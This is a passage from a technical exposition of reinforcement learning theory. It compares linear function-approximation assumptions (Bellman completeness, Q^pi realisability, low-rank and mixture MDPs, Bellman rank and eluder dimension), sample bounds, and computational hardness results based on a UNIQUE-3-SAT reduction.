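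Every linear MDP is Bellman complete, but a Bellman-complete problem can have nonlinear transitions. Suppose a lamp is on or off at step 2, and the features ignore it. At step 1, going left turns the lamp on and going right turns it off. Both actions have reward 0 and the same feature vector. At step 2, one action has reward 0.5 and the other 0, whether the lamp is on or off. Any linear function of the step-2 features has the same maximum in both lamp states, so its Bellman backup is the same for left and right, as it must be to be linear in their shared feature vector. But the problem is not a linear MDP with these features, because left and right lead to different states, and in a linear MDP actions with the same feature vector have the same next-state distribution.

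The lamp is an example of a stronger form of aggregation, in which states in the same group share their rewards and their probabilities of moving to each group. This form always gives completeness, because the Bellman update of a function that is constant on each group is also constant on each group. Aggregating states that share only Q*, like u and v, may not give completeness.

### Linear values for every policy

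Linear Q^π realisability requires the action-value function of every policy to be linear in φ:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = w_h^\pi \cdot \phi(s,a) \qquad \text{for all } \pi, h, s, a.$$

Linear MDPs satisfy this by the calculation above. Q* is linear too, because it is the action-value function of an optimal policy, but V* need not be, as the disc example shows.

Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan note in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* that $Q^\pi$ realisability does not imply completeness, and attribute the result to Andrea Zanette and co-authors. To see why, suppose both actions at z in the example with u and v give reward 0.5. Nothing the learner does at step 2 then affects its reward, so going left at step 1 has value 0.5 at both u and v under every policy, and every $Q^\pi$ is linear. But the linear function that assigns 0.8 to both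 actions at z has a Bellman update of 0.8 at (u, left) and 0.5 at (v, left), which is not linear. Completeness fails because it concerns all linear functions, including those that are not the values of any policy.

Completeness does not imply Q^π realisability either. In the lamp example, the maximum in the Bellman update does not depend on whether the lamp is on, but a policy's choice of action can. If a policy chooses the good action when the lamp is on and the bad one when it is off, going left at step 1 is worth 0.5 and going right is worth 0, although the two have the same features.

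Tkachuk and colleagues distinguish a second form of completeness, in which a policy's own choice of action replaces the maximum:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi q)(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[q(s',\pi(s')) \,\big|\, s,a\big].$$

If the linear functions are closed under this update for every π, then every $Q^\pi$ is linear, because we can compute it by starting from zero after the last step and applying the update backwards. In the lamp example, the linear functions are closed under the update with the maximum but not under this update for every π.

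### Unknown features

Transitions and rewards in a low-rank MDP have the same form as in a linear MDP, but the learner knows only a class Φ of candidate feature maps that contains the true one, φ*. Block MDPs are an example. They have a few hidden states, and each observation can come from only one of them, but the learner does not know which. For instance, a robot's camera might produce a different image at every step while the robot is always in one of 20 positions. Du and colleagues take φ*(image, action) to be the vector of probabilities of the 20 possible next positions.

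If Φ contains M maps with d coordinates each, the learner can concatenate them into one map with Md coordinates. The problem is then an ordinary linear MDP, but the sample complexity grows polynomially with M. If Φ is a class of neural networks, M may be extremely large, so a useful bound should depend on M only through ln M.

Q-type Bellman rank does not give such a bound, because it can grow in proportion to M for a low-rank MDP. In Q-type errors, the policy $\pi_f$ that gathers the data also chooses the action at the step under test. Suppose an episode has one step and four equally likely states. At every state, action 1 gives reward 0 and action 2 gives reward ½. Three wrong candidates predict that action 1 gives reward 1 at two of the states: candidate A at states 1 and 2, B at 1 and 3, and C at 1 and 4. Their other predictions are correct. Each candidate's policy plays action 1 exactly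 where the candidate overestimates its reward. The Q-type errors are as follows.

| Policy that gathers the data | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B's | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C's | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

This table has rank 3. The same pattern exists whenever the number of states N is a power of two, with N − 1 wrong candidates and rank N − 1. Yet each of these problems is a low-rank MDP with two features, because each candidate's prediction, paired with a constant, can serve as a feature map in Φ.

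### V-type Bellman rank and the number of actions

In the original form of Bellman rank, called V-type, the candidate under test chooses the action at step h. In the example above, candidate A's V-type error is ½ whichever policy gathers the data, because the starting state has the same distribution under every policy. The same is true of B and C, so the V-type rank is 1 for any N.

In general, write $B_g(s)$ for the Bellman error of candidate g at state s when it takes its own greedy action:

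$$B_g(s) = V_{h,g}(s) - r_h(s,\pi_g(s)) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1,g}(s') \,\big|\, s, \pi_g(s)\big].$$

The state at step h comes from the transition before it, which factors through φ*. The V-type error for h > 1 is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[B_g(s_h)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[\phi^*(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\big] \cdot \sum_s \mu_{h-1}(s)\,B_g(s).$$

Both vectors have d coordinates, no matter how complicated the candidates are. The learner does not need to know φ*, because BiLin-UCB never uses the two vectors themselves.

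A learner that reuses its data has to pick the action at step h at random, and it weights each episode by

$$A \cdot \mathbf{1}\{a_h = \pi_g(s_h)\}.$$

The average is correct, but with 100 actions, about 99 episodes in 100 contribute nothing and the remaining one counts a hundredfold. The variance of the estimate is up to about A times as large as without the weights, and so is the batch the learner needs. The random action also changes the rest of the episode, so each step needs a batch of its own. Du and colleagues' bound for V-type Bellman rank d is

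$$\frac{d^2 H^7 A \ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes up to logarithms, where N is now the number of candidates. They compare it with $d^2H^5A/\varepsilon^2$ for OLIVE, the algorithm with which Nan Jiang and co-authors introduced Bellman rank.

For linear MDPs the factor A is unnecessary, since LSVI-UCB avoids it. For low-rank MDPs the problem itself can require it. Suppose there is one state and one step, and one of A actions gives reward 1 while the others give 0. For each action i, let Φ contain the map whose first coordinate is 1 for action i and 0 otherwise, and whose second coordinate is always 1. Then d = 2 and ln M = ln A, but the learner has to try about half the actions on average. A learner that knew the true map would know which action gives reward 1 without trying any.

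Neither type of rank is always smaller. Jin and colleagues point out that Bellman-complete linear problems have low Q-type rank but can have arbitrarily large V-type rank. Other problems, for example the linear quadratic regulator, have low rank of both types but still call for the Q-type version. In this standard control problem, the next state is linear in the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. The actions form a continuum, so a bound proportional to A is infinite.

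A low-rank MDP need not satisfy the linear Q*/V* assumption, because linear MDPs are a special case of low-rank MDPs and need not satisfy it. Conversely, the example with a million successors shows that an MDP can satisfy the assumption without being low-rank, whatever features the learner chooses for the transitions.

### Mixtures of known models

In a linear mixture MDP the learner knows features of whole transitions, and the unknown is a short list of weights $\alpha_h$:

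$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \alpha_h \cdot \phi(s,a,s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \alpha_h \cdot \phi_r(s,a).$$

In the simplest case, each coordinate of φ(s,a,s') is a complete model of the environment, such as a simulator with a particular friction setting, and the entries of $\alpha_h$ are the weights used to mix the models.

The optimal values need not be linear even when the transitions are known up to d numbers. Let the state s be a number between 0 and 1. Action 1 leads to a winning state with unknown probability p, and action 2 does so with known probability s. Otherwise the next state is a losing one. The reward is 1 in the winning state and 0 in the losing state. This is a mixture of two known models, one in which action 1 always wins and one in which it always loses, with weights p and 1 − p. The optimal value is V*(s) = max(p, s), which has a kink at s = p. By the same argument as for the disc,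 no finite-dimensional ψ can represent V* for every p. If we add an earlier step at which neither action changes s or gives a reward, Q* at that step is also max(p, s). No finite-dimensional φ can represent it for every p, so the problem is also outside the linear MDPs, the Bellman-complete problems and those with linear Q^π.

BiLin-UCB can still learn linear mixtures, with a different discrepancy function. When the learner runs the policy of f, it tests how well another candidate g predicts f's value function at the next state. Since f is fixed at that point, g's prediction is linear in its weights $\alpha_h$, and the average error is

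$$(\alpha_h - \alpha_h^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\Big[\sum_{s'} V_{h+1,f}(s')\,\phi(s_h,a_h,s') + \phi_r(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The values of f can be arbitrarily complicated because they appear only in the policy's vector. The resulting bound has the form $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$.

Conversely, linear Q* and V* do not reduce the transitions to a few unknown weights. In the aggregation example with a million starting states, going left from each of them may lead to any distribution over the successors that gives an average value of 0.5. A learner that knows only the groups has to allow for all these possibilities, and a mixture would need at least a million known models to cover them. A linear MDP need not be a small mixture either. With the single feature φ = 1, the next state has the same distribution after every action, but this can be any distribution over the states.

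### Bellman eluder dimension

Jin and colleagues' Bellman eluder dimension replaces linear algebra with a count of surprises. The Bellman residual of a candidate f at step h is the function

$$b_f(s,a) = Q_{h,f}(s,a) - r_h(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q_{h+1,f}(s',a') \,\big|\, s,a\big].$$

A distribution ν over state-action pairs is ε-independent of $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ if some candidate satisfies

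$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[b_f]\big)^2} \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{but} \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}_\nu[b_f]\big| > \varepsilon.$$

A distribution is independent of earlier ones if some candidate looks right on all of them but wrong on the new one. The dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is independent of those before it, with the same accuracy threshold, at least ε, used throughout. The distributions may be those that the candidates' greedy policies produce, or single state-action pairs.

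If the Q-type Bellman rank is d, the first version of the Bellman eluder dimension is at most of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. This dimension is therefore small for linear Q*/V* models, where the rank is at most $d_1 + d_2$. It is also small for the disc example, so a low dimension does not imply that V* is linear. Jin and colleagues prove that their class is strictly larger than its predecessors. For every m, there is a problem whose Bellman eluder dimension is at most 5 but whose Bellman rank and ordinary eluder dimension are both at least m.

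They also analyse a Q-type version of OLIVE, which needs only realisability. Like BiLin-UCB, it runs the policy of the most optimistic surviving candidate. If that candidate has a large Bellman error, it picks one step where the error is large and eliminates every candidate with a clear error at that step. Elimination can happen at most d times per step, so a surviving candidate's errors add up over at most d batches at any step, whereas BiLin-UCB's tolerance must cover all dH rounds. This saves a factor of H. When the total reward is at most 1, the bound is $H^3d^2\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, where ln N measures the size of the class. For linear Q* and V*, ln N is of order d, so the bound becomes $d^3H^3/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ for BiLin-UCB.

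Jin and colleagues' other algorithm, GOLF (global optimism based on local fitting), has a still better sample bound of $H^2d\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, but it assumes completeness. It uses the same kind of subtracted squared errors as OPERA. For Bellman-complete linear problems the bound becomes $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$. The bound does not extend to all linear Q*/V* models, since the example with u and v has linear Q* and V* but is not complete.

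Bilinear classes and problems of low Bellman eluder dimension overlap, but neither contains the other. In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables, each of which depends on only a few variables of the previous state. Factored MDPs are bilinear in a slightly extended sense but can have a very large Bellman eluder dimension. Their transitions have a short description, but their value functions can be so complicated that, as Wen Sun and co-authors proved, algorithms that work only with value functions need on the order of $2^H$ samples in the worst case. Conversely, nonlinear function classes of low eluder dimension need not have any bilinear form. Even where both notions apply, the two dimensions can differ in size. If a Bellman-complete class consists of increasing functions of w·φ(s,a), the Bellman eluder dimension is of order d. The dimension in Du and colleagues' extended framework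 is of order $d^2$, because the framework uses squared errors and its vectors have a coordinate for each pair of features.

### The implications side by side

Rewards in the table are at most 1 per step, so the rates are $H^2$ times those for a total reward of at most 1. The rates omit constants and logarithms, except for ln N, where N is the size of the candidate class. In the last two columns, all feature maps are fixed in advance and have finite dimension.

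| Assumption | What must be linear | What the learner knows | Episodes needed | Follows from linear Q*/V*? | Implies linear Q*/V*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Q*/V* | Q* in φ, V* in ψ | φ and ψ at every state | $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ (BiLin-UCB), $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ (OLIVE) | – | – |
| Groups of states with equal Q* | nothing further | the groups | as above, with one feature per group and per group-action pair | no | yes |
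| Linear MDP | transitions and rewards in φ | φ | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | no | no |
| Linear Bellman completeness | Q* and every Bellman update of a linear function | φ | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | no | no |
| Linear Q^π realisability | $Q^\pi$ in φ for every policy | φ | $C^3d^3H^7/\varepsilon^2$ recorded episodes that cover all policies up to a factor C | no | no |
| Low-rank MDP | transitions and rewards in φ* | a class that contains φ* | $d^2H^5A\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ | no | no |
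| Linear mixture MDP | transitions and rewards in the unknown weights | the models to be mixed | $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ | no | no |
| Q-type Bellman rank d | average Bellman errors, as inner products | a class that contains Q* | $d^2H^5\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ | yes | no |
| Bellman eluder dimension d, for greedy policies | nothing | a class that contains Q* | $d^2H^5\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ | yes | no |

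## Few samples but long computation

BiLin-UCB learns a linear Q*/V* model from polynomially many episodes, but before each batch it must find the most optimistic candidate that fits its data. No one knows a fast way to do this. A 2022 result shows that no algorithm can solve all linear Q*/V* models in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, so the difficulty lies in the learning problem itself.

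### The optimisation in each round

BiLin-UCB maximises the predicted starting value $\theta_1 \cdot \psi(s_1)$, which is linear in the candidate's parameters. Each batch's average error is also linear in these parameters, so the parameters that satisfy the limit on the sum of squared errors form a convex set. Standard solvers quickly maximise a linear function over such a set.

Consistency makes the problem hard because the consistent class is a union of convex cones. The problem is convex within a single cone, but the number of cones can grow exponentially with the number of states.

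Keeping only the inequalities $w_h \cdot \phi(s,a) \le \theta_h \cdot \psi(s)$ would make the set convex. But it would also admit candidates like the one with θ = 0.2 in the two-step example, which overestimates the starting value even though all its Bellman errors are zero. An optimistic learner would select such candidates.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) contrasts this global optimism with a local kind that needs less computation. LSVI-UCB, for example, runs backward regression and adds a bonus to the value of poorly explored feature directions. This takes polynomial time, but the regression has to remain valid after the bonus changes the next step's values. In a linear MDP it does, because the Bellman update of any function is linear in the features. Under Bellman completeness, the usual bonuses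 can make the regression invalid because they are not linear in the features. Linear Q* and V* guarantee even less, since the Bellman update of a slightly wrong linear estimate need not be linear.

### Turning a formula into a decision process

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is hard by reducing a logic puzzle, UNIQUE-3-SAT, to it. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses, each joining three literals (variables or negated variables) with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the v variables makes every clause true. UNIQUE-3-SAT is the same problem with a promise that at most one assignment makes every clause true.

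The reduction turns a formula into an MDP with three actions and deterministic transitions. Each state contains an assignment and a level l, the number of steps taken so far. The episode starts with every variable false. In each state, the learner sees the first clause that the assignment violates, and each action flips one of that clause's three variables. At least one of these flips brings the assignment closer to the solution w*, because w* satisfies the clause and so differs from the current assignment on at least one of the clause's variables.

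The episode ends when the learner finds w* or reaches level H. It then pays a reward of 1 with probability

$$g(l,w) = \Big(1 - \frac{l + \mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)}{H+v}\Big)^r$$

and otherwise 0, where dist counts the variables on which two assignments differ and r is a parameter of the construction. All earlier rewards are 0. A correct flip raises l by 1 and lowers the distance by 1, which leaves g unchanged, while a wrong flip raises both. The best policy therefore makes only correct flips, and V* equals g at every state.

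Take the formula

$$(a \lor b \lor c) \wedge (\neg a \lor b) \wedge (a \lor \neg b) \wedge (\neg c),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The shorter clauses can repeat a literal to reach three. The second and third clauses force a and b to be equal, the last makes c false, and the first then makes a and b true. The only solution is TTF, writing T for true and F for false. With r = 2 and H = 9, the first states are as follows.

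| Assignment (a, b, c) | Level | First violated clause | Variables the learner can flip | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFF | 0 | a ∨ b ∨ c | a, b or c | 0.69 |
| TFF | 1 | ¬a ∨ b | a or b | 0.69 |
| FTF | 1 | a ∨ ¬b | a or b | 0.69 |
| FFT | 1 | ¬c | c | 0.44 |
| TTF | 2 | none | – | 0.69 |

Flipping a and then b solves the formula, and the learner then earns the reward with probability $(10/12)^2 \approx 0.69$. Flipping c first wastes two steps, because the learner has to flip it back. If the learner is still one flip away from the solution at level 9, it earns the reward with probability only 1/36.

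V* is linear for the same reason as in the cube problem: it is a polynomial in the coordinates of the hidden answer. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the example has

$$V^*(s) = \frac{(21 - 2l + w \cdot w^*)^2}{576}.$$

The entries of θ* are the 13 products of at most two coordinates of w* (one constant, three single coordinates and nine pairs), and the entries of ψ(s) are their coefficients. Q* is linear in the same products. In general there are at most $2v^r$ products. Unlike the cube problem, this MDP satisfies the full assumption, including consistency at every state.

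### Consistency as a restatement of the formula

Unlike in the lower bounds on samples, the features here give information about the hidden answer, because they describe the possible moves, which depend on the formula. Suppose the learner considers a candidate whose parameters encode an assignment u instead of w*. At a state where the first violated clause is C, there are two cases.

- If u satisfies C, some flip brings the current assignment closer to u. The best action value equals the state value, and the candidate is consistent there.
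- If u violates C, it agrees with the current assignment on all of C's variables. Every flip then leads away from u, so the best action value is too low.

The candidate therefore passes the consistency test at this state exactly when u satisfies C. In the example, the candidate for FFF has value 1 at the start, but the best action there is worth only 0.69. The tests at the four unsolved states in the table cover the four clauses, so only the candidate for TTF passes them all.

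A learner with unlimited computing time could thus identify w* among these candidates before its first episode. Checking one candidate against one clause is easy, but finding a candidate that passes every check requires solving the formula, which can take a very long computation even when the problem needs few samples.

### From a fast learner to a fast solver

Suppose someone has a fast learning algorithm and wants to use it to solve a formula. They can simulate the MDP. The formula determines the moves and the features, and it is easy to check whether an assignment is a solution. Only the rewards at level H depend on the unknown w*, and the simulation replaces them with 0.

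The learner is very unlikely to notice the replacement. Kane and colleagues set $H = v^r$, so the probability of a reward at level H is at most about $v^{-r(r-1)}$, or roughly $d^{-(r-1)}$, where d is the number of features. With v = 100 and r = 3, there are about two million features, and the reward appears with probability at most one in a trillion. Reaching the solution by correct flips alone gives an expected reward above 0.999. If the learner runs in time $d^q$, choosing r = 8q makes the rewards at level H too rare for it to find.

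If the learner succeeds with probability 9/10 in the true MDP, it still succeeds with probability at least 7/8 in the simulation. A policy within 1/4 of the optimum must end at w*, because V* at the start is at least 1/2 and stopping anywhere else is worth less than 1/4. The solver follows the returned policy and answers "yes" only if it ends at a satisfying assignment, so it never answers "yes" for a formula without a solution. Otherwise it answers "no". A learning algorithm that runs in time $d^q$ would solve UNIQUE-3-SAT in time of order $v^{16q^2+8q}$, which is polynomial in v for any fixed q.

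Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1985 that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for UNIQUE-3-SAT would imply NP = RP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes". Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

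Two actions are enough for the same conclusion. One action flips the clause's third variable, and the other leads to an intermediate state where the learner chooses between the first two. The intermediate state is worth as much as its parent unless both of these variables are already correct, in which case the learner has to make a wrong flip. The indicator for this case is

$$\tfrac14\,(1 + w_i w_i^*)(1 + w_j w_j^*),$$

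which is quadratic in w*. (The paper prints minus signs here, but the argument is the same.) V* is then a polynomial of degree 2r, and the number of features rises to about $2v^{2r}$. Binary choices work here because only two options remain at an intermediate state, so a small set of products can represent its value.

The theorem is that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm running in time polynomial in d can find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum with probability 9/10. This holds even with two actions, deterministic transitions and a simulator that returns a reward, a next state or a feature vector for any state in constant time. It therefore also holds for online learners and under the weaker assumptions that only Q* or only V* is linear. With two actions, TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries, but by the theorem its running time cannot also be polynomial unless NP = RP.

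### An exponential bound from a game in rounds

The conjecture that NP and RP differ rules out polynomial time but not times only slightly longer. A stronger conjecture, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, is that for some constant c > 0 no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time $2^{cv}$. Under this hypothesis, the 2022 construction gives a lower bound of the form $d^{\,c' \log d/\log\log d}$ for a constant c′, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The bound is limited because the rewards at level H have probability about $d^{-(r-1)}$, so a learner that plays about $d^{r-1}$ episodes starts to see them and can use them to locate w*.

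Making these rewards exponentially small, for example by letting g fall like $e^{-l-\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)}$, would hide them. But V* would then be an exponential function of the distance, which a small number of products cannot represent. In 2023, Kane and colleagues solved this by dividing the episode into rounds, as in the cube problem, and making the final reward a product with one factor per round. Factors from completed rounds depend only on the learner's past moves, so they are known numbers and do not raise the degree of V* in w*. Many rounds can therefore make the reward exponentially small while V* remains a low-degree polynomial.

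A round has v steps and offers each variable once.

1. As long as some violated clause contains only variables that the learner has not yet used in this round, the learner has to flip one of that clause's variables.
2. When no such clause is left, the game offers the remaining variables one at a time, and the learner can flip or skip each.

If the learner flips x variables in round i, the reward's probability is multiplied by a polynomial approximation of

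$$\exp\Big(-\frac{x}{v^{q-1}(3 - i/h)}\Big),$$

where h is the number of rounds and q is a parameter. A last factor of the same kind accounts for the variables that are still wrong at the end. The denominator shrinks as i grows, so a flip costs slightly more in each later round. The best policy is therefore to correct every wrong variable at the first opportunity, and any variable that it can no longer correct in this round waits until the next. At most two factors of V* then depend on w*. Approximations of degree p give a polynomial of degree at most 2p and about $2v^{2p}$ features.

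As in the cube problem, forced flips keep the final reward small. Each round needs many forced flips, and here they must come from violated clauses so that a correct flip is always available. An arbitrary formula may have assignments that violate only one clause, so the construction starts from formulas in which each variable appears in at most b clauses and which are either satisfiable or have no assignment that satisfies more than a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses, for constants b and ε. Known reductions turn any 3-SAT formula into one of these without making it much longer. The game ends as soon as the learner satisfies more than this fraction, since that proves the formula satisfiable. Until then, at least a fraction ε of the clauses are violated at the start of each round, and using up a variable removes at most b of them. Each round therefore forces at least εv/b flips.

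With p = 2 and q = 4, there are about $v^3$ rounds. Each multiplies the probability by at most $1 - c/v^2$ for a constant c, so an unsolved game pays with probability of order $e^{-cv}$. Both d and H are about $v^4$, up to constants and logarithms. Under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can therefore find a policy within 1/8 of the optimum in time

$$\exp\big(\tilde O(\min(d^{1/4},\,H^{1/4}))\big),$$

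where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The theorem is for three actions and success probability 9/10, again with deterministic transitions.

### How fast exhaustive search can be

Kane and colleagues also give upper bounds for deterministic transitions and a constant number of actions. One algorithm lays a fine grid over the possible parameter vectors of Q*, plays the greedy policy of each grid point and keeps the best. If a grid point predicts every action value to within ε/(2H), its greedy policy loses at most ε. The grid has about $\exp(d \log(Hd/\varepsilon))$ points, up to a constant in the exponent. With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is at least $10^{28}$ policies.

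Another algorithm, credited to Ruosong Wang, is faster when episodes are short. It divides the H steps into $\sqrt H$ blocks of $\sqrt H$ steps and tries every action sequence within a block. For H = 100 and two actions, it tries 1,024 sequences from each starting point instead of $2^{100}$ for the whole episode. At the end of each block, it keeps at most d state-action pairs whose features span those of all the pairs found there. It then works backwards, estimating Q* at these pairs and extending the estimates to the others by linearity. Errors can grow by a factor of about 2d per block, so the estimates at the last block must be extremely precise. The total time is about $\exp(\sqrt H \log d)/\varepsilon^2$, again up to a constant in the exponent.

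The better of the two takes time $\exp(\tilde O(\min(d,\sqrt H)))$. When d and H are both around 10,000, the exponent is 10 in the lower bound and 100 in the upper bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. A variant of the game with p = 2 log v and q = 2 raises the lower bound to $\exp(\sqrt H)$, up to logarithms in the exponent, but it needs at least $H^{\log H}$ features. It was left open in 2023 whether the same bound holds when d is polynomial in H, and whether the time must be exponential in d when H is polynomial in d. The known construction that forces time exponential in d needs episodes of exponential length.

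### Noise in the rewards is decisive

All transitions in these games are deterministic, so the rewards at the end are the only source of randomness. If each reward were exactly g(l, w) instead of a coin toss with that probability, the problem would be easy. According to Kane and colleagues, the algorithm of Wen and Van Roy would then solve it in time of order dH.

In the small formula, if rewards were not random, a learner that ends at level 9, one flip from the solution, would observe 1/36 and could calculate its distance from w*. The distance is linear in w*, so measurements at enough different assignments would determine w* by linear algebra. When the reward is a coin toss, the learner usually sees 0 and needs many visits even to estimate the probability, about a trillion in the example with 100 variables.

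Learning is easy with exact rewards, but this does not make 3-SAT easy, because the solver could no longer simulate the MDP. To produce the rewards, it would need the exact distance to a solution it does not know, and if it returned 0 instead, the learner could detect the simulation.

Requiring a suboptimality gap also rules out these games, because near level H the differences between their action values are as small as the rewards, which leaves no useful gap. Kane and colleagues (2022) give such a gap as an example of an extra condition that could make efficient computation possible.

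### Completeness with deterministic transitions

Noisy rewards are less of an obstacle under linear Bellman completeness. The 2026 algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues allows random rewards and starting states but requires deterministic transitions. Its running time and number of episodes are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. It assumes that expected rewards are linear in the features, with parameters of length at most $\sqrt d$, and that the learner can find the action with the largest w·φ(s,a) at any state. If there are finitely many actions, the learner can try them all.

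The algorithm first explores without using the observed rewards. For each step, it keeps a subspace spanned by the feature directions found so far. To find a new direction, it defines a reward equal to the feature vector's component in some direction outside the subspace and computes a policy that maximises it. Since transitions are deterministic and this reward has no noise, backward regression solves exact equations, and completeness guarantees that they have a linear solution. If the policy often produces features outside the subspace, the algorithm adds a direction, which can happen at most d times per step.

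It estimates the real rewards only after that, by regression on data from at most d policies per step that together cover the relevant directions. It then plans as if the estimates were exact. Their average error is small under every policy, so the errors only add up over the H steps. In the SAT games, by contrast, the learner would have to infer a large value near the solution from tiny differences between rewards far from it.

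Earlier algorithms had stricter requirements. One by Runzhe Wu and co-authors, for the same deterministic setting, has to maximise linear functions over the features of all states and actions, according to Mhammedi and colleagues. Another, by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra, allows random transitions, but its complexity is exponential in the number of actions and it needs a bound on the parameters of Q-functions.

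### When every policy has linear values

The frozen policy iteration of Ke and colleagues gives a similar result when the action-value function of every policy is linear. It also needs deterministic transitions, but rewards may be random and an adversary may choose the starting states. If the data cover the feature vectors of all actions at a state, the algorithm acts greedily there. Otherwise it tries an action that the data do not cover.

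After each episode, the algorithm records only the last uncovered state-action pair and the sum of the rewards from that point on. Every later state in the episode was known, and the algorithm never changes its action at a known state. Because transitions are deterministic, all later policies would follow the same path from the recorded pair, so the recorded sum remains a valid label for the current policy's action value, although the algorithm may never see that state again. If transitions were random, another attempt from the same pair could lead to unknown states, where the policy still changes. Ke and colleagues leave this case open.

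With high probability, the algorithm uses a policy more than ε below the optimum in at most order $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A variant with several levels of accuracy has regret of order $\sqrt{d^2H^6T}$ over T episodes. Both bounds omit logarithmic factors. For a fixed accuracy, both algorithms run in time polynomial in d, H, T and the number of actions. In tests on the CartPole and InvertedPendulum control tasks, the algorithm performed better with freezing than without it.

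*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that handles random transitions. It learns from recorded episodes that cover every policy up to a factor C, so it does not have to explore. The algorithm works backwards and solves one convex regression per step, which requires labels whose average is linear. At a later state where the estimated action values differ by at least twice their uncertainty, it cuts off the recorded rewards and substitutes a cautious estimate of the state's value. This estimate lies between the true values of the worst and best actions, so some random mixture of the two has that value. At other states, the label continues with the recorded rewards. The labels are then unbiased estimates of a real policy's action values, which are linear by assumption. The learner never has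 to compute this policy. For fixed d, H and C, the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Linear values for only some policies

Linear values for all policies make computation easier than linear values for the optimal policy alone, but *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) shows that linear values for a large family of policies may not be enough. In its setting, the learner gets a set of policies whose action-value functions are all linear in φ and only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in the set.

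One such set contains every policy that is greedy for a linear function of a second feature map. Coming within 0.05 of the best policy in this set is NP-hard, even for a learner that can query any state. Another set contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random, with higher probability for those with higher linear scores. For this set, the randomised exponential time hypothesis implies that reaching a small enough constant error takes time exponential in $d^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. Both sets are infinite, so the number of policies with linear values does not determine whether computation is easy.

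The table compares these results for finitely many actions. "Polynomial" refers to running time.

| Assumption | Transitions | Access | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Q* and V*, two actions | deterministic | any state | not polynomial unless NP = RP |
| Linear Q*, deterministic rewards | deterministic | episodes | polynomial |
| Linear MDP | random | episodes | polynomial |
| Linear Bellman completeness | deterministic | episodes | polynomial |
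| Linear Bellman completeness, bounded parameters | random | episodes | polynomial for a fixed number of actions |
| Linear $Q^\pi$ for all policies | deterministic | episodes | polynomial |
| Linear $Q^\pi$ for all policies | random | local simulator | polynomial |
| Linear $Q^\pi$ for all policies | random | recorded episodes that cover all policies | polynomial |
| Linear $Q^\pi$ for a set of greedy policies | any | any state | not polynomial unless P = NP |

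## Inexact features and fixed data sets

BiLin-UCB's guarantee assumes that the features represent Q* and V* exactly and that the learner can run new episodes with policies it chooses. In practice, features often come from a designer's guess or a trained network and fit only approximately. A learner may also have only old records, such as a hospital's treatment histories.

### Small errors can empty the consistent class

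Suppose the features fit up to an error η. At every step some pair $(w_h^*, \theta_h^*)$ then satisfies

$$|Q_h^*(s,a) - w_h^* \cdot \phi(s,a)| \le \eta, \qquad |V_h^*(s) - \theta_h^* \cdot \psi(s)| \le \eta \qquad \text{for all } s, a.$$

With inexact features, requiring exact consistency can exclude every useful candidate. In the earlier example with φ(s,1) = (s, 0), φ(s,2) = (0, s) and ψ(s) = s, every w was consistent. If ψ changes only at s = ½, from 0.5 to 0.51, the equation at s = 1 still requires θ = max(w₁, w₂), but the one at s = ½ requires 0.51θ = 0.5 max(w₁, w₂). Both hold only if θ = 0, so every remaining candidate predicts the value 0 at every state. This happens even if no policy reaches s = ½.

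The learner can relax the constraint to

$$\big|\max_a\, w_h \cdot \phi(s,a) - \theta_h \cdot \psi(s)\big| \le 2\eta \qquad \text{for every state } s.$$

The best-fitting pair satisfies the relaxed constraint, because its largest action value and its state value both lie within η of V*. The telescoping sum for a candidate pair's overestimate now contains a mismatch of up to 2η at each step, which adds at most 2Hη. The best-fitting pair may also undervalue the starting state by up to η, so relaxing the constraint adds at most (2H + 1)η to the error in total.

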